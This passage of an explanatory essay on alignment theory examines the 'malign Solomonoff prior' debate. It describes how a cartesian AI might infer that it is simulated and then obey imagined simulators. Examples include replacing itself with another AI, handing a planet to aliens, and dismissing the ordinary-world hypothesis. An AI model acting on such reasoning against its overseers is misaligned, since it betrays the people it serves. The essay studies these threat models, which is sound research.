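This counts as reasoning under the definition above, because no input passes through the network. But it uses every weight and requires more computation than a single run. Tracking how each pair of units varies together takes at least on the order of *n* runs' worth of work for a network *n* units wide, which would be hundreds of runs at a width of 256. The method saves computation only because the question is about an average, and estimating that average as precisely by running the network would take many more runs. Running the network is the better way to find out what it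 does with one particular input.

The guarantees cover networks with random weights, but an agent's weights come from training. Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator for trained networks will need access to the training history. They conjecture that a method with this information can match any other method of estimation by reasoning about the network's structure. *Low probability estimation* gives a version called the matching sampling principle, which covers anything one can estimate from random samples. If the conjecture is right, it should be possible to estimate, without running any games, how often one chess-playing network beats another. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture "bold", and nobody has proved it.

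A method of this kind may not give people much insight into the network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and colleagues work, wants algorithms that start from a formal explanation of a network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says this explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to understand. Finding it could also take a great deal of computation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often an AI model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. ARC is still working on random networks and has announced a public contest to improve its estimates for them.

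### No shortcut works for every agent

Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns what a program does, as opposed to how its text is written. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour.

For example, suppose someone had a checker that could tell whether any given chess program would ever make an illegal move. For any program M, we could write a chess program that first runs M and then makes an illegal move if M stops. Running the checker on this chess program would tell us whether M stops. Turing proved that no general method can do this, so the checker can't exist.

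Rice's theorem doesn't apply to agents with a known time limit, since one can run such an agent until the limit and see what it does. But there is no general way to do this much faster. Suppose a predictor, F, needed only half a million steps to predict what any program would answer to a yes-or-no question within a million steps. Someone could then write a program, D, that reads the text of a program, uses F to predict what that program will answer when given its own text, and answers the opposite. If D is given its own text, it has plenty of time to run F and reverse the prediction, so F is wrong about D.

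Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used this kind of argument in 1965 to prove the time hierarchy theorem. The theorem implies that some problems with inputs of size *n* can be solved in about *n*³ steps but not in about *n*². Similar gaps exist at every scale, so enough extra time always makes more problems solvable.

The two theorems show that every general method fails on some program, but they don't imply that any particular agent is hard to predict. The program that adds up numbers has a shortcut, and so does the chess program that checks its moves. Even D is easy to predict for anyone who knows what F will predict. It is usually very hard to prove that a particular agent has no shortcut that works on new questions.

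A reasoner that gives probabilities can also avoid being completely wrong about programs like D. Garrabrant and colleagues consider statements that are true exactly when the inductor's own price for them on a certain day is below 80 cents. A price clearly below 80 cents would be too low because it would make the statement true, and a price clearly above 80 cents would be too high because it would make the statement false. The inductor learns to set a price so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it is on. The inductor can't do better than this, but its price does little to help anyone tell whether the statement is true.

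### Two agents that predict each other

If two agents try to predict each other by simulation, they may never finish. Suppose two programs, A and B, are playing the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program can read the other's source code and is written to simulate the other and copy its choice. If A finished, its run would include a complete run of B, so A would take more steps than B. By the same reasoning, B would take more steps than A. Both can't be true, so the programs run forever.

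In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and colleagues described programs that avoid this by looking for a proof. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When such a program meets an exact copy of itself, both searches succeed, even though each program's choice depends on a proof about the other's. Let C be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. It follows from how the program works that if there is a proof of C, then C is true. By Löb's theorem (1955), a system of arithmetic that can prove "if there is a proof of C, then C" can also prove C. So a proof exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate. If the opponent always defects, there is no proof that it will cooperate (assuming that the system doesn't prove falsehoods), so the program defects too.

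These first programs search through infinitely many proofs, which no bounded agent can do. In 2019 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches of limited length, and showed that the programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. The proof they find can be short because it doesn't list the steps of either search. But finding it may take an enormous amount of time, because a simple search goes through every shorter proof first.

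Simulation can also work if something stops the regress. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates with a small fixed probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations can end at any level. If the probability is 10%, the chain runs through ten programs on average. The last one cooperates, and every program above it copies that choice. This takes far less computation than a long search for a proof, but both programs still need to read each other's source code.

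*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement. Its agents learn from experience, and their hypotheses describe whole universes that contain the agent and all other agents. Each agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations. If it learns that another agent resembles it, its own choice becomes evidence about what the other will do. Two agents could resemble each other because they share an origin, like two AI systems built from the same model, or because they arrived separately at the same solution.

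The Solomonoff prior favours universes whose agents are similar to each other, because those universes take fewer bits to describe. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent. Two unrelated agents then take 2,000 bits, while two copies of the same agent take 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to reuse the description. If everything else is equal, the universe with two copies has nearly 2^1000 times the weight of the universe with two unrelated agents before any data come in.

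The agents can predict each other correctly only if each agent's hypotheses include the true universe, which contains the other agents and their beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues call this the grain-of-truth property. Their most general agents get it from a reflective oracle, which no bounded agent has. With it, the agents can model each other to any depth (infinite-order theory of mind).

An agent can treat its similarity to another agent as evidence without the oracle, and the two don't have to be identical. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. If the agent assigns probability *p* to the other making the same choice as it does, it can expect 3*p* points from cooperating and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) from defecting. Cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about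 71%. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how good the news would be that one had done it. A causal decision theorist would reply that the agent's choice has no effect on the other's, and would defect even against an exact copy.

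## The reply that the inductor infers and does not simulate

Kosoy denies Christiano's second premise, that the hypothesis runs on part of the agent's resources. Suppose an agent comes to suspect that a distant civilisation is simulating it. Christiano would say its inductor has found a program that contains this civilisation and is carrying out the civilisation's computations. Kosoy would say the inductor has a theory of which civilisations exist and what they tend to want, and infers from it what they would do. The civilisations' thinking then uses none of the agent's computing steps, so the agent can't be misusing those steps.

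Kosoy replies that the inductors she worries about don't run the attacker. She doesn't dispute that running a much smarter hypothesis would be wasteful, so that objection still applies to an inductor that does run its hypotheses, such as cut-off induction.

If Kosoy is right, Christiano can't be as confident that a well-built agent will avoid the problem. When an agent only reasons about attackers, the hypothesis it weighs is a theory about them, and its predictions are no better than the agent's own inferences. The agent therefore runs nothing smarter than itself, even though the attackers are smarter than it is. It could make good use of every computational step and still reach the conclusion that worries Kosoy.

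### The story of the Holy One

Kosoy presented the reasoning as a fable in her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. An agent wakes up in a chalk circle, with language and reasoning skills but no memories. Seven wizards call it the Holy One. Their leader, El'Azar, explains that creatures from the Abyss are gnawing through a weak spot in the world of Bayaria, and that the wizards have worked for thirty years on a spell to summon a being clever enough to repair it. The agent finds that it badly wants to help whoever summoned it, and assumes that the spell put this wish there. It then reasons as follows:

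1. It studies Bayaria until it understands the world's laws far better than the local scholars do. The repair now looks easy.
2. It asks why it is the Holy One and not El'Azar, a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. It wants a theory that explains its own observations, and these depend on who it is as well as on the world's laws.
3. It works out which universes with simple laws produce intelligent life, and what the minds in them are like. It can't predict any one universe in detail, but it can estimate statistics over all of them.
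4. It finds that many simple universes contain civilisations that would want to simulate a world like Bayaria.
5. It notices that such a simulation would explain why it is the Holy One. The simulators would concentrate on the Holy One's point of view and record it in the simplest parts of their universe that they can control, so that the Holy One would conclude it was in a simulation.
6. It draws that conclusion, and decides that the simulators are the ones who really summoned it.

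In one ending, the agent tries to give the simulators what they want. In the other, it expects them to change the simulation, and predicts that Bayaria will soon depart from its apparent laws. The second ending depends only on the agent's beliefs, but the first depends on how the spell worded the agent's goal, since a wish to help El'Azar by name would not have passed to the simulators.

*Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform* calls the study in steps 3 and 4 metacosmology and describes it as a hypothetical field. It would study the simple mathematical laws that give rise to intelligent life, the range of things the resulting minds want, and the resources and broad development of their civilisations. It would then combine these findings into probabilities for specific simulation hypotheses. Kosoy warns that the knowledge could be dangerous to have, and that people who acquired it would need to commit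 beforehand to refusing blackmail from simulators.

### Where the simulation hypothesis saves bits

The Holy One is a cartesian agent, meaning that its hypotheses are about its own observations and actions, as if it stood outside the world. The laws of physics don't single out any observer, so a cartesian agent can't predict what it will see from those laws alone. It also needs a bridge rule, which specifies where in the universe the agent is and how to translate the state of that place into observations, such as the brightness of each pixel in its camera. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Alexander Appel think the bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics do.

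Simulators can make their own bridge rule much shorter. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy suggests that the simulators could write the agent's observations into their equivalent of electron spins, which, unlike camera pixels, are easy to describe in terms of basic physics. The simulation hypothesis also doesn't have to specify the agent separately, because the simulators choose it themselves for reasons that follow from their goals.

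The table gives a toy comparison of how the bits add up. The 128-bit figure is Xu's guess of 16 bytes, and the other numbers are invented.

| Part of the hypothesis | Ordinary world | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of the agent's apparent universe | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Simulators' universe, and where in it to read | none | 128 bits |
| Bridge rule for the agent's sensors | 228 bits | none |
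| Total | 628 bits | 528 bits |

The apparent laws take the same number of bits under both hypotheses, so the simulation hypothesis is shorter whenever the ordinary bridge rule takes more than 128 bits. Here it is shorter by 100 bits, the saving Kosoy uses as her example, which makes it 2^100, or about 10^30, times as likely. The figures in the table are for simulators that target only this agent. If they simulated a million agents in the same way, the hypothesis would need about 20 more bits to specify which one this was.

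Wyeth accepts that the argument comes down to this comparison, but he doubts that the simulators save many bits. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, he writes that the ordinary hypothesis has to specify that its sensors are on a robot or a brain rather than, say, inside a star. Simulators can skip most of this specification because they care only about decision-makers. But their universe is full of intelligent life, so defining intelligence must take few extra bits once their physics has been described. An honest program could therefore use their physics to define intelligence, then use that definition to find the agent in our universe. If so, finding the agent can't take many more bits than describing the simulators' physics, and the simulators have no drastic advantage. This argument doesn't obviously account for the bits needed to translate physics into pixels,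 which Kosoy emphasises.

Wyeth also compares the argument to a bad proof of God's existence. A thinker who considers their mind separate from the physical world might be surprised to be a conscious being rather than a rock, and infer that a conscious creator must have taken a personal interest in them. Wyeth now believes that Solomonoff induction would give more weight to such an argument than people do, because running on a computer inside the world would be unexpected under its prior, and evidence that it was doing so would need some explanation.

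The conclusion depends on who is reasoning, which is suspicious. The milkmaid could learn all the metacosmology that the Holy One knows, but if the simulators record only the Holy One's observations, their existence doesn't explain why she is the milkmaid. Kosoy made this point about AI in the interview. The AI and its user have the same evidence about the world, yet the AI concludes that it is in a simulation and the user should not. Robert Aumann proved that rational agents with the same prior can't disagree once their probabilities are common knowledge. According to Kosoy, the theorem doesn't apply to cartesian agents because each defines its prior from its own point of view, so they don't really share one.

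Kosoy and Appel give another example of the same bias. A Cartesian agent can describe "all my pixels turn black" very briefly, so adding that something extraordinary happens afterwards takes few extra bits. Such an agent would be seriously unsure what happens after somebody throws a towel over its camera, although in terms of physics that event is complicated and unimportant.

An obvious objection is that an inductor soon learns a few hundred bits. By the mixture bound, it loses at most 628 bits more than the ordinary hypothesis in the table, however long it runs. Kosoy and Appel reply that practical algorithms often learn much more slowly. Their example is a game in which the agent must guess a password and learns only whether each guess was right. A password of 10 binary digits takes about 500 guesses on average, and one of 40 digits takes about 550 billion. They add that an inductor can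 use data to eliminate the junk hypotheses quickly, but may take a long time to separate the few that predict well, and that a rare wrong prediction can still be important.

### The conditions for the attack

Kosoy's review names three conditions under which an agent could end up like the Holy One:

- **A bias towards simple explanations.** Without it, saving 100 bits would gain the simulators nothing.
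- **Cartesianism.** Without it, the ordinary hypothesis would have no long bridge rule to pay for.
- **Enough reasoning power to work out metacosmology.** An agent that never thinks about simulators can't act on what they want.

She considers the bias towards simplicity necessary for any powerful agent. Relying on the agent's ignorance of metacosmology is dangerous, because the protection would disappear as the agent became more capable. That leaves cartesianism as the condition to remove. (She has also considered an "atheist prior" that would exclude simulation hypotheses from the start, but expects it to be very difficult to build.)

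Kosoy's list does not include unlimited computing power, and this is her main disagreement with Xu. He treats the Solomonoff prior as a strange way to reason, and suggests that the problem might not matter in practice because the prior is so hard to compute. Kosoy thinks Solomonoff induction misleadingly makes the danger seem to come from running the attackers' universe, because its hypotheses include that whole universe as a program and it has the computing power to run it. A real agent could never simulate such a universe precisely, but it could still suspect that the universe exists.

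Inference can weaken the effect of a penalty on running time. The speed prior of Filan and colleagues penalizes a run of 10^100 steps by 332 bits, far more than the simulators' 100-bit advantage in the table. But if an agent can infer in 10^12 steps what the simulators would do, the penalty is only about 40 bits. The simulation hypothesis would still be ahead by 60 bits, a factor of about 10^18. Kosoy says the attack can apply to speed priors and to neural networks.

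### Hypotheses that leave questions open

A learning problem is called realizable if one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. Solomonoff induction meets this condition in any computable world. Kosoy and Appel point out that an agent inside its world does not, because it can't hold a full description of something larger than itself. Kosoy therefore thinks the argument about simulators needs a theory of learning in which every hypothesis may be incomplete.

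Her own candidate is infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Appel. AXRP (2021) describes it as a modification of Bayesian decision theory for agents whose environment may not be among the possibilities they can consider. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. The agent judges each policy by how it would do under the worst of them, without choosing between them. For example, a hypothesis might specify that every second bit will be 0 and leave the others unspecified. An agent can learn this and rely on it without modeling what produces the other bits.

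A theory of simulators could have the same form. It might specify only that they will imitate our world faithfully until an important decision and then reward a certain kind of choice. The agent could take its everyday predictions from its ordinary model of the world, since a faithful simulation looks the same. It would need extra reasoning only about the moment when the simulation stops matching the world.

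This makes Kosoy's reply coherent, but she has not proved that a bounded agent would reason this way. She says in her review that she is offering an informal picture and leaving the formal analysis for the future. The fable shows how an agent could come to believe in simulators without simulating them, but it can't show how likely that is.

### An attack through the agent's own model

The AI alignment wiki Arbital had described a similar attack earlier, in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. In that attack, a distant superintelligence could simulate so many copies of an AI that the AI could no longer assume it was the original. If the AI's goals referred to whatever causes its observations, such as the programmers behind the keystrokes it receives, the superintelligence could change what the AI believed about those causes. Arbital credits Christiano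 with noticing the problem, and Rolf Nelson with an earlier, narrower proposal.

Arbital attributes the harm to the AI's own model of the distant mind, not to any direct contact with it, so the attack works only if the AI thinks about distant superintelligences. The AI must reason about what causes its observations, expect distant minds to care about its part of the universe and to use a logical decision theory, and have goals that can be manipulated through its beliefs. An agent with a logical decision theory chooses as if it were also determining what others will correctly predict about its choice. Such an agent has a reason to run the simulations, because running them makes the AI's prediction that it would do so correct.

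This supports Kosoy on the second premise, since it describes the whole attack without the victim running the attacker. But the mechanism differs from hers, because Arbital's superintelligence relies on the number of copies. An AI that considers itself equally likely to be the original or any of a million copies gives itself about a one-in-a-million chance of being the original. That gives the attack an advantage of about 20 bits, which doesn't depend on bridge rules. According to Arbital, the attack should work even on an AI that treats itself as part of the world. Removing cartesianism would therefore take away the advantage in Kosoy's argument but could leave this one.

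Arbital advises keeping most AI systems from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. A commenter on the page thought it futile to stop a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that humans can imagine, but was optimistic about more straightforward precautions.

### What statistics about minds can reveal

The attack can succeed only if the agent knows what the simulators want it to do, and it has to work that out for itself because they can't tell it. The real agent's observations come from the real world, so it would never see a message that the simulators wrote across the sky in their simulations.

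Kosoy and Appel admit that this takes some knowledge. In their version, a cartesian AI called Kappa believes that an agent called Mu, in a purely hypothetical universe, may be simulating it. They write that Kappa must predict Mu's motivations "in some detail", which it can do if its metacosmology is good enough. But the Holy One knows only statistics about many universes. Wyeth lists the same requirement among the obstacles to the attack, and expects such reasoning to be hard and approximate.

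The amount of detail required depends on what the simulators demand. In the interview, Kosoy imagines simulators who want the AI to replace itself with a different AI. Something wonderful happens in the simulation if it obeys, and something horrible if it doesn't. By the time the real AI discovers that no reward has come, it has already replaced itself. Statistics about minds could hardly supply the replacement's exact code, but a capable AI could write that code itself if it knew roughly what the simulators valued.

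Rough knowledge may also be enough to sway a choice between a few options. Suppose the agent is practically certain that it is in a simulation, and that ten kinds of simulators might be running it. Each kind rewards a different action with 1 point and everything else with 0. If the most common kind has a probability of 30% and the others share the rest equally, the action it rewards is worth 0.3 points on average and each of the others about 0.08. The agent therefore takes that action, even though a different kind is probably simulating it. If the ordinary world has a probability of only 10^−30, the consequences there would have to be more than 10^29 times as important as the simulators' rewards to change the decision.

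If all ten kinds are equally likely, their rewards give the agent no reason to prefer one of the ten actions to another. So the simulators need one demand to stand out, though they don't need the agent to identify them. Simulators who understood this would have a reason to agree on demands that a distant reasoner could easily guess.

Statistics are less help in deciding whether the simulations exist. Arbital notes that a distant superintelligence would prefer to be believed without running any. A commenter on the page argues that it would run them if the AI's model of it were good enough to detect a bluff, especially since simulating an early AI takes very little computation. An agent that knows only averages can't detect an individual bluff. Each civilisation could then skip the simulations without changing the agent's estimate, and if most did, an accurate estimate would be that simulations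 are rare. The attack therefore seems to need a more exact theory of minds than the fable gives the Holy One, unless civilisations choose as if their decisions were linked.

None of this rescues the charge of waste, because an agent with a poor theory of distant minds isn't running them either.

### The doubt about 95% confidence

A commenter on Kosoy's review found this line of thought weird by human standards. Concrete, vivid motives tend to move people more than abstract ones, and the commenter was confident that no metacosmological argument could motivate them to stab their family. Kosoy asked them to suppose they were highly confident that simulators would send the whole family to hell if the commenter refused, and would revive everyone and send them to heaven if the commenter obeyed. She wrote that stabbing relatives for their own good would still be counterintuitive, but that surgeons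 also do something counterintuitive when they cut people open.

The commenter then said that the confidence was hard to accept. They couldn't imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind. Even if everything within the argument pointed to a simulation, they would still doubt whether metacosmology was the right thing to be thinking about.

Suppose the agent in the example with ten kinds of simulators has such a doubt, and assigns 5% probability to this style of reasoning being mistaken and the world being ordinary. The consequences in the ordinary world then need to be only about four times as important as the simulators' reward to decide the matter. Without the doubt, they needed to be more than 10^29 times as important.

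Kosoy replied that the doubt was probably just a symptom of not knowing metacosmology. She asked the commenter to imagine that metacosmology could explain detailed features of physics, such as the precise values of certain constants. A theory that correctly predicted ten decimal digits of a constant would gain about 33 bits over theories that left those digits to chance, enough to overcome far more than a 5% starting doubt. But this is a stronger case than the one in her fable. In Bayaria, the simulation hypothesis explains none of the world's laws particularly well, and its whole advantage comes from explaining why the agent is the Holy One. The milkmaid could check a prediction about a physical constant, but she has no reason to be impressed by an explanation of why the agent is the Holy One.

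The commenter also asked whether Kosoy herself would side with the attackers if she studied metacosmology for long enough and, if not, why an equally smart AI would. Her account of cartesianism suggests an answer. A person who doesn't treat their own point of view as special has no long bridge rule to explain away. A cartesian AI can be just as intelligent and still have one, and its intelligence would only help it find the simulators' explanation.

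A cartesian AI might still have room for the commenter's doubt. In the discussion on Arbital, one participant pointed out that an ideal inductor also weighs predictors that reject the simulation argument, some of which are quite simple. If adding such a rejection to an otherwise good predictor takes *k* bits, the simulation hypothesis can lead by at most about *k* bits. The same participant thought that an AI that kept expecting its simulators to intervene should learn from its failed predictions, perhaps after the hundredth. Another objected that the AI might not be making an error, since the distant superintelligence could really be running a million copies of it. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would then not remove this belief.

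Kosoy worries that one mistake may be enough, or that the AI may never discover its mistake. Daniel Filan, who interviewed her for AXRP, described simulators who threaten something terrible if the AI ever departs from a certain policy. An AI that believes them never tests the threat.

The commenter on her review hoped that an AI could stop and ask a person whenever its motives conflicted. Kosoy answered that an AI that stops at every tiny conflict will never do anything, so its designers have to let it ignore hypotheses below some level of probability. For a cartesian AI with the hypotheses in the table, the ordinary-world hypothesis falls below that level.

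## Whether it is wasteful to learn about the world through other reasoners

Christiano agreed with Kosoy that an agent is better off inferring what other reasoners would do than thinking by running them, and he called the inferring agent's situation "not completely pathological". But he thought it still seemed bad "in a similar way", because the agent reasons about the world by reasoning about other agents who reason about the world, when it could learn their lessons directly and apply them as they would.

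This version of the objection doesn't depend on the premise that Kosoy rejects. Here Christiano argues that the agent learns about the world indirectly, through other reasoners, which takes extra computing steps whether the agent simulates those reasoners or only draws inferences about them.

Before Kosoy joined the discussion, Christiano had mentioned, in his reply to Wentworth, a creature that uses mathematical reasoning to estimate features of the Solomonoff prior without running any of its programs. He thought it would have similar trouble even in a computable universe. The creature might prove that certain short programs contain civilisations, estimate how much weight those programs have, and adopt the result as its own probabilities. If malign hypotheses have most of the weight, an accurate estimate will reflect that. So Christiano can't base his view that malign priors rarely matter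 in practice only on the claim that a sensible agent won't run its attackers. He also needs a reason why the agent won't reason its way to them, and he argues that learning about the world through other reasoners is a wasteful detour.

Whether learning about the world through another reasoner wastes resources depends on that reasoner's role. It may be an unnecessary step between the agent and the facts, a source of evidence about the facts, or a cause of what the agent is trying to predict.

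### A needless middle step

Suppose an agent wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow. A forecaster uses a simple rule about air pressure that is right 90% of the time. The agent knows the rule and has the same pressure readings, so it can apply the rule itself with the same accuracy.

If the agent instead tries to infer what the forecaster will conclude, it still has to apply the rule, and it must also consider whether she might misread her barometer or be in a hurry. Suppose it infers her conclusion correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of hers. Its forecast is then right 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the time. The agent has done more work for a worse forecast, so Christiano's charge is correct in this case.

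It is less clear what the agent should do if it doesn't know the rule. In Taylor's rocket model, taking over another reasoner's method could be hard even for an agent that carried out all of that reasoner's computation. An agent that only infers has less information. It may conclude that a distant civilisation that is very good at physics has a correct theory of turbulence, without knowing what the theory is. To find out, it would have to develop the theory itself, so reasoning about the civilisation wouldn't have helped. This supports Christiano's view that the detour is useless, but it also limits his remedy, because the agent can't access the lessons he wants it to learn directly.

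Imagining another reasoner can still be the shortest way to establish a fact. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board, and one of them always succeeds. Suppose the player who moves second had a strategy that always won. The first player could place a stone anywhere, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would always win too, which is impossible. So the first player must have a winning strategy. On a large board, nobody could establish this by going through every possible game. But the argument doesn't identify any winning moves, so the agent learns that a perfect player moving first would win, but not how to play that well.

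### A source of evidence

Now suppose the forecaster has satellite pictures and the agent doesn't. The agent thinks rain and no rain are equally likely. The forecaster announces rain, and she is right 90% of the time whether she announces rain or no rain. The agent's probability of rain rises to 90%, and its expected log loss falls from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits. The agent had to reason about the forecaster only enough to judge her reliability, while getting the same information directly would have required a satellite.

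A market price can do the same for many reasoners at once. Suppose 101 farmers have each noticed one sign of whether there will be a frost, and each sign is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A contract that pays a dollar if there is a frost closes above 50 cents whenever most of the signs point to frost. If frost and no frost were equally likely beforehand, the price will be on the correct side of 50 cents about 98% of the time. Anyone can read the price in a second, but collecting the signs would take visits to 101 farms.

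Learning from other reasoners isn't wasteful in either case, because they have information that the agent couldn't get with fewer resources. However, the simulators in Kosoy's fable aren't a source of evidence in this sense. The Holy One infers their existence and aims from metacosmology. It has never heard from them, so it has no report of their beliefs to learn from.

The reasoners that could give a bounded reasoner evidence are the ones around it. Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* includes a scene in which an oracle, an AI that answers questions, has handed a farmer's planet over to aliens. The oracle explains that it and the farmer are probably in a simulation created to influence oracles like itself. The farmer asks why anyone trying to do that would simulate the life of a destitute farmer in great detail.

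The farmer's question is a good one, but a cartesian oracle may learn nothing from hearing it. His doubt is evidence only if he is more likely to express it in the ordinary world than in the simulation. If the simulators imitate the ordinary world faithfully, the simulated farmer will ask exactly the same thing. The two hypotheses then predict his words equally well, so their relative weights don't change.

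Kosoy hopes to remove this obstacle with physicalist agents, whose hypotheses describe the universe itself, including which computations it carries out. Such an agent locates itself by finding where the universe runs its program, so it needs no bridge rule. In her interview with AXRP, Kosoy conjectured that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree, because none of them gives its own point of view special status. If so, a physicalist oracle and a farmer who reasoned in the same way couldn't keep disagreeing so widely. She told Christiano that she had neither a proof nor an exact statement of the theorem.

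She also raised a difficulty with using another agent's lessons. A cartesian agent's knowledge is about its own observations, so a lesson such as "my left sensor goes dark after the bell" is useless to an agent with different sensors. Kosoy told AXRP that Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, had asked what it could mean for agents with different vantage points to talk about a shared truth. She answered that they can share facts about which programs are running and what those programs output. Without some such common subject matter, Christiano's direct learning requires a translation, and the agent may have to reason about the other reasoner to produce one.

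### A cause of what the agent observes

Suppose an agent wants to know whether a shop will be open today. The shopkeeper closes on public holidays, but she has misread her calendar and thinks today is one. An agent that checks only the date will wrongly predict that the shop will be open, while an agent that knows about her mistake will correctly predict that it will be closed.

In this case, reasoning about the shopkeeper is the direct way to learn the fact in question, because her reasoning produces it. The agent therefore needs to know what she believes, even where she is wrong. Thinking about drivers while crossing a road is worthwhile for the same reason.

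The same is true of the things that reasoners make. One commenter on Xu's post wanted a program for compressing photographs to be influenced by intelligent agents in other universes, and saw this influence as a useful feature of the Solomonoff prior. Agents in many universes would presumably build wheels and buildings with straight walls, so a prior that reflected this would compress pictures of such things better. The proposal relies on agents as the makers of what appears in a photograph, and doesn't depend on what they know.

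Simulators would be causes in this sense if they existed. As long as they copy the ordinary world faithfully, reasoning about them is an unnecessary step in forecasting the weather, and Christiano's charge of waste holds. The charge fails when they depart from the ordinary world, because what happens then depends on what they want.

The discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* includes a case in which such departures would be common. In it, an imaginary civilisation called Predictoria makes its predictions with the Solomonoff prior, and another, Adversaria, simulates civilisations like Predictoria in order to influence them. If civilisations at Predictoria's stage are fairly likely to become like Adversaria later, and each one that does runs a great many simulations, the simulated Predictorias far outweigh the real one. Predictoria should then constantly expect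 its physics to break down, perhaps in many different ways because different simulators want different things.

A cause that acts so often is easy to test. Suppose Predictoria gives a 10% chance each day to a visible departure from its physics. Each uneventful day lowers the log odds of that hypothesis, relative to one that predicts no departures, by log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. After a year the total reduction is about 55 bits. Simulators who wait for one decisive moment avoid nearly all of this reduction.

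If the simulators don't exist, all the thought an agent gives them is wasted in hindsight, and it may do great harm. But this is a different fault from the one Christiano described. The agent would mistakenly believe in a cause that doesn't exist, and it could do so even while using every computing step as well as its beliefs allowed.

### Simulators and the fine-structure constant

Kosoy answered Christiano's rejoinder with a counterexample about why the fine-structure constant has the value it does. This constant, about 1/137, measures the strength of the electromagnetic force between charged particles. Physicists have measured it to about ten digits, but no accepted theory explains its value. Kosoy asked Christiano to suppose that metacosmology could explain it, because this is the value that simulators like to simulate. Kosoy suggested that it would then be completely rational for an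 AI to reason about the world by reasoning about the simulators.

She said she didn't mean the familiar explanation that life could not exist if the constant were very different. Any world with observers has a value that permits them, whether or not it is simulated, so this fact doesn't favour simulators. The simulators' tastes would have to narrow the value down further.

A correct prediction would then add weight to the simulation hypothesis, but only if it followed from the theory's existing assumptions about simulators. If somebody looks up the measured value and adds the assumption that simulators prefer numbers near 1/137, stating that assumption takes about as many bits as it saves in predicting the value.

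Under these conditions, reasoning about simulators is ordinary explanation, like an archaeologist explaining the regular spacing of some stones by supposing that people wanted a wall. Kosoy had already asked Christiano what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true hypothesis can't, once nobody needs bridge rules. A successful prediction of the constant would be one answer. But nobody has such a prediction, and she offered the example only as a supposition.

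Kosoy's example rules out a general principle that good reasoning never goes by way of other reasoners, but it doesn't refute everything in the rejoinder. Christiano objected to learning about the world through other agents' knowledge of it. In the example, the simulators' preferences explain the constant, and the AI never uses anything they have found out about our universe, so there is no finding of theirs that it could learn directly instead. Christiano could therefore agree that the AI is being rational here and still say that it shouldn't consult imaginary simulators about the weather.

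Christiano didn't answer this question in the thread. His next comment addressed a different part of Kosoy's message, about agents that judge policies by their consequences. He suggested that malign hypotheses might dominate his expectations about his own experiences but not about the things he considers morally valuable. An agent that agreed could accept that simulators explain the constant and still act for the sake of the ordinary world. This suggestion concerns how the agent should act and doesn't settle whether its reasoning was wasteful.

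### A physicist inside the agent

Kosoy conceded a point to Christiano in a different discussion, with the commenter who doubted that anyone could be 95% confident in metacosmology. She thought a cartesian agent might learn to reason like a physicalist, though she warned that the idea was still unclear to her and that she might be confused. One of the cartesian agent's hypotheses could itself be a physicalist agent whose goal is roughly to make itself a likely hypothesis. The physicalist agent would study the laws of physics, work out where in the universe the cartesian agent is, and use both to predict the cartesian agent's observations.

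Not every cartesian agent can do this. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy considered AIXI, an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff induction to choose its actions. A physicalist hypothesis has to refer to the agent's own program to find the agent in the universe. AIXI can't be computed, so its program would be infinitely long, and so would the hypothesis. Kosoy suggested a way around this for an agent with access to a computer that can run programs, a setting she calls Turing reinforcement learning. The computer might be able to run a short version of the agent's program, and the hypothesis could refer to that version. In her toy example, AIXI's computer has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any program will ever stop. A short program can implement AIXI on that computer.

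The outer agent does run this inner agent, so here Kosoy accepts the premise she rejected for simulators. She also accepts that the outer agent performs worse than it would if it did the same reasoning with all its resources, because the inner agent has to be computationally simpler than the agent that contains it. She credits Christiano with noticing this. If the outer agent has 10^12 steps for a question and gives the inner agent a tenth of them, it can use only 10^11 steps to reason about physics.

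Kosoy wondered whether people learn physics this way. Because the method is inefficient, they would probably use it only where they need it and rely on more direct models elsewhere. Suppose a direct model answers a question in 10^9 steps and the inner physicist takes 10^10. Sending 1,000 questions to the inner physicist takes 10^13 steps. If only 50 need physics and direct models handle the rest, the total is about 1.45 × 10^12. She suggested that this inefficiency might help explain why humanity took so long to start doing science properly, and why people resisted the idea that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe and, later, the idea of evolution. That is a guess, and historians have many other explanations for the delay.

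Learning about the world through another reasoner looks like a milder form of Christiano's waste. The agent uses part of its own resources to run a reasoner that is itself reasoning about the world. The waste is milder because the agent can confine it to questions about physics, and because the other reasoner doesn't have to be much smarter than the agent, only better at physics than the agent's direct models.

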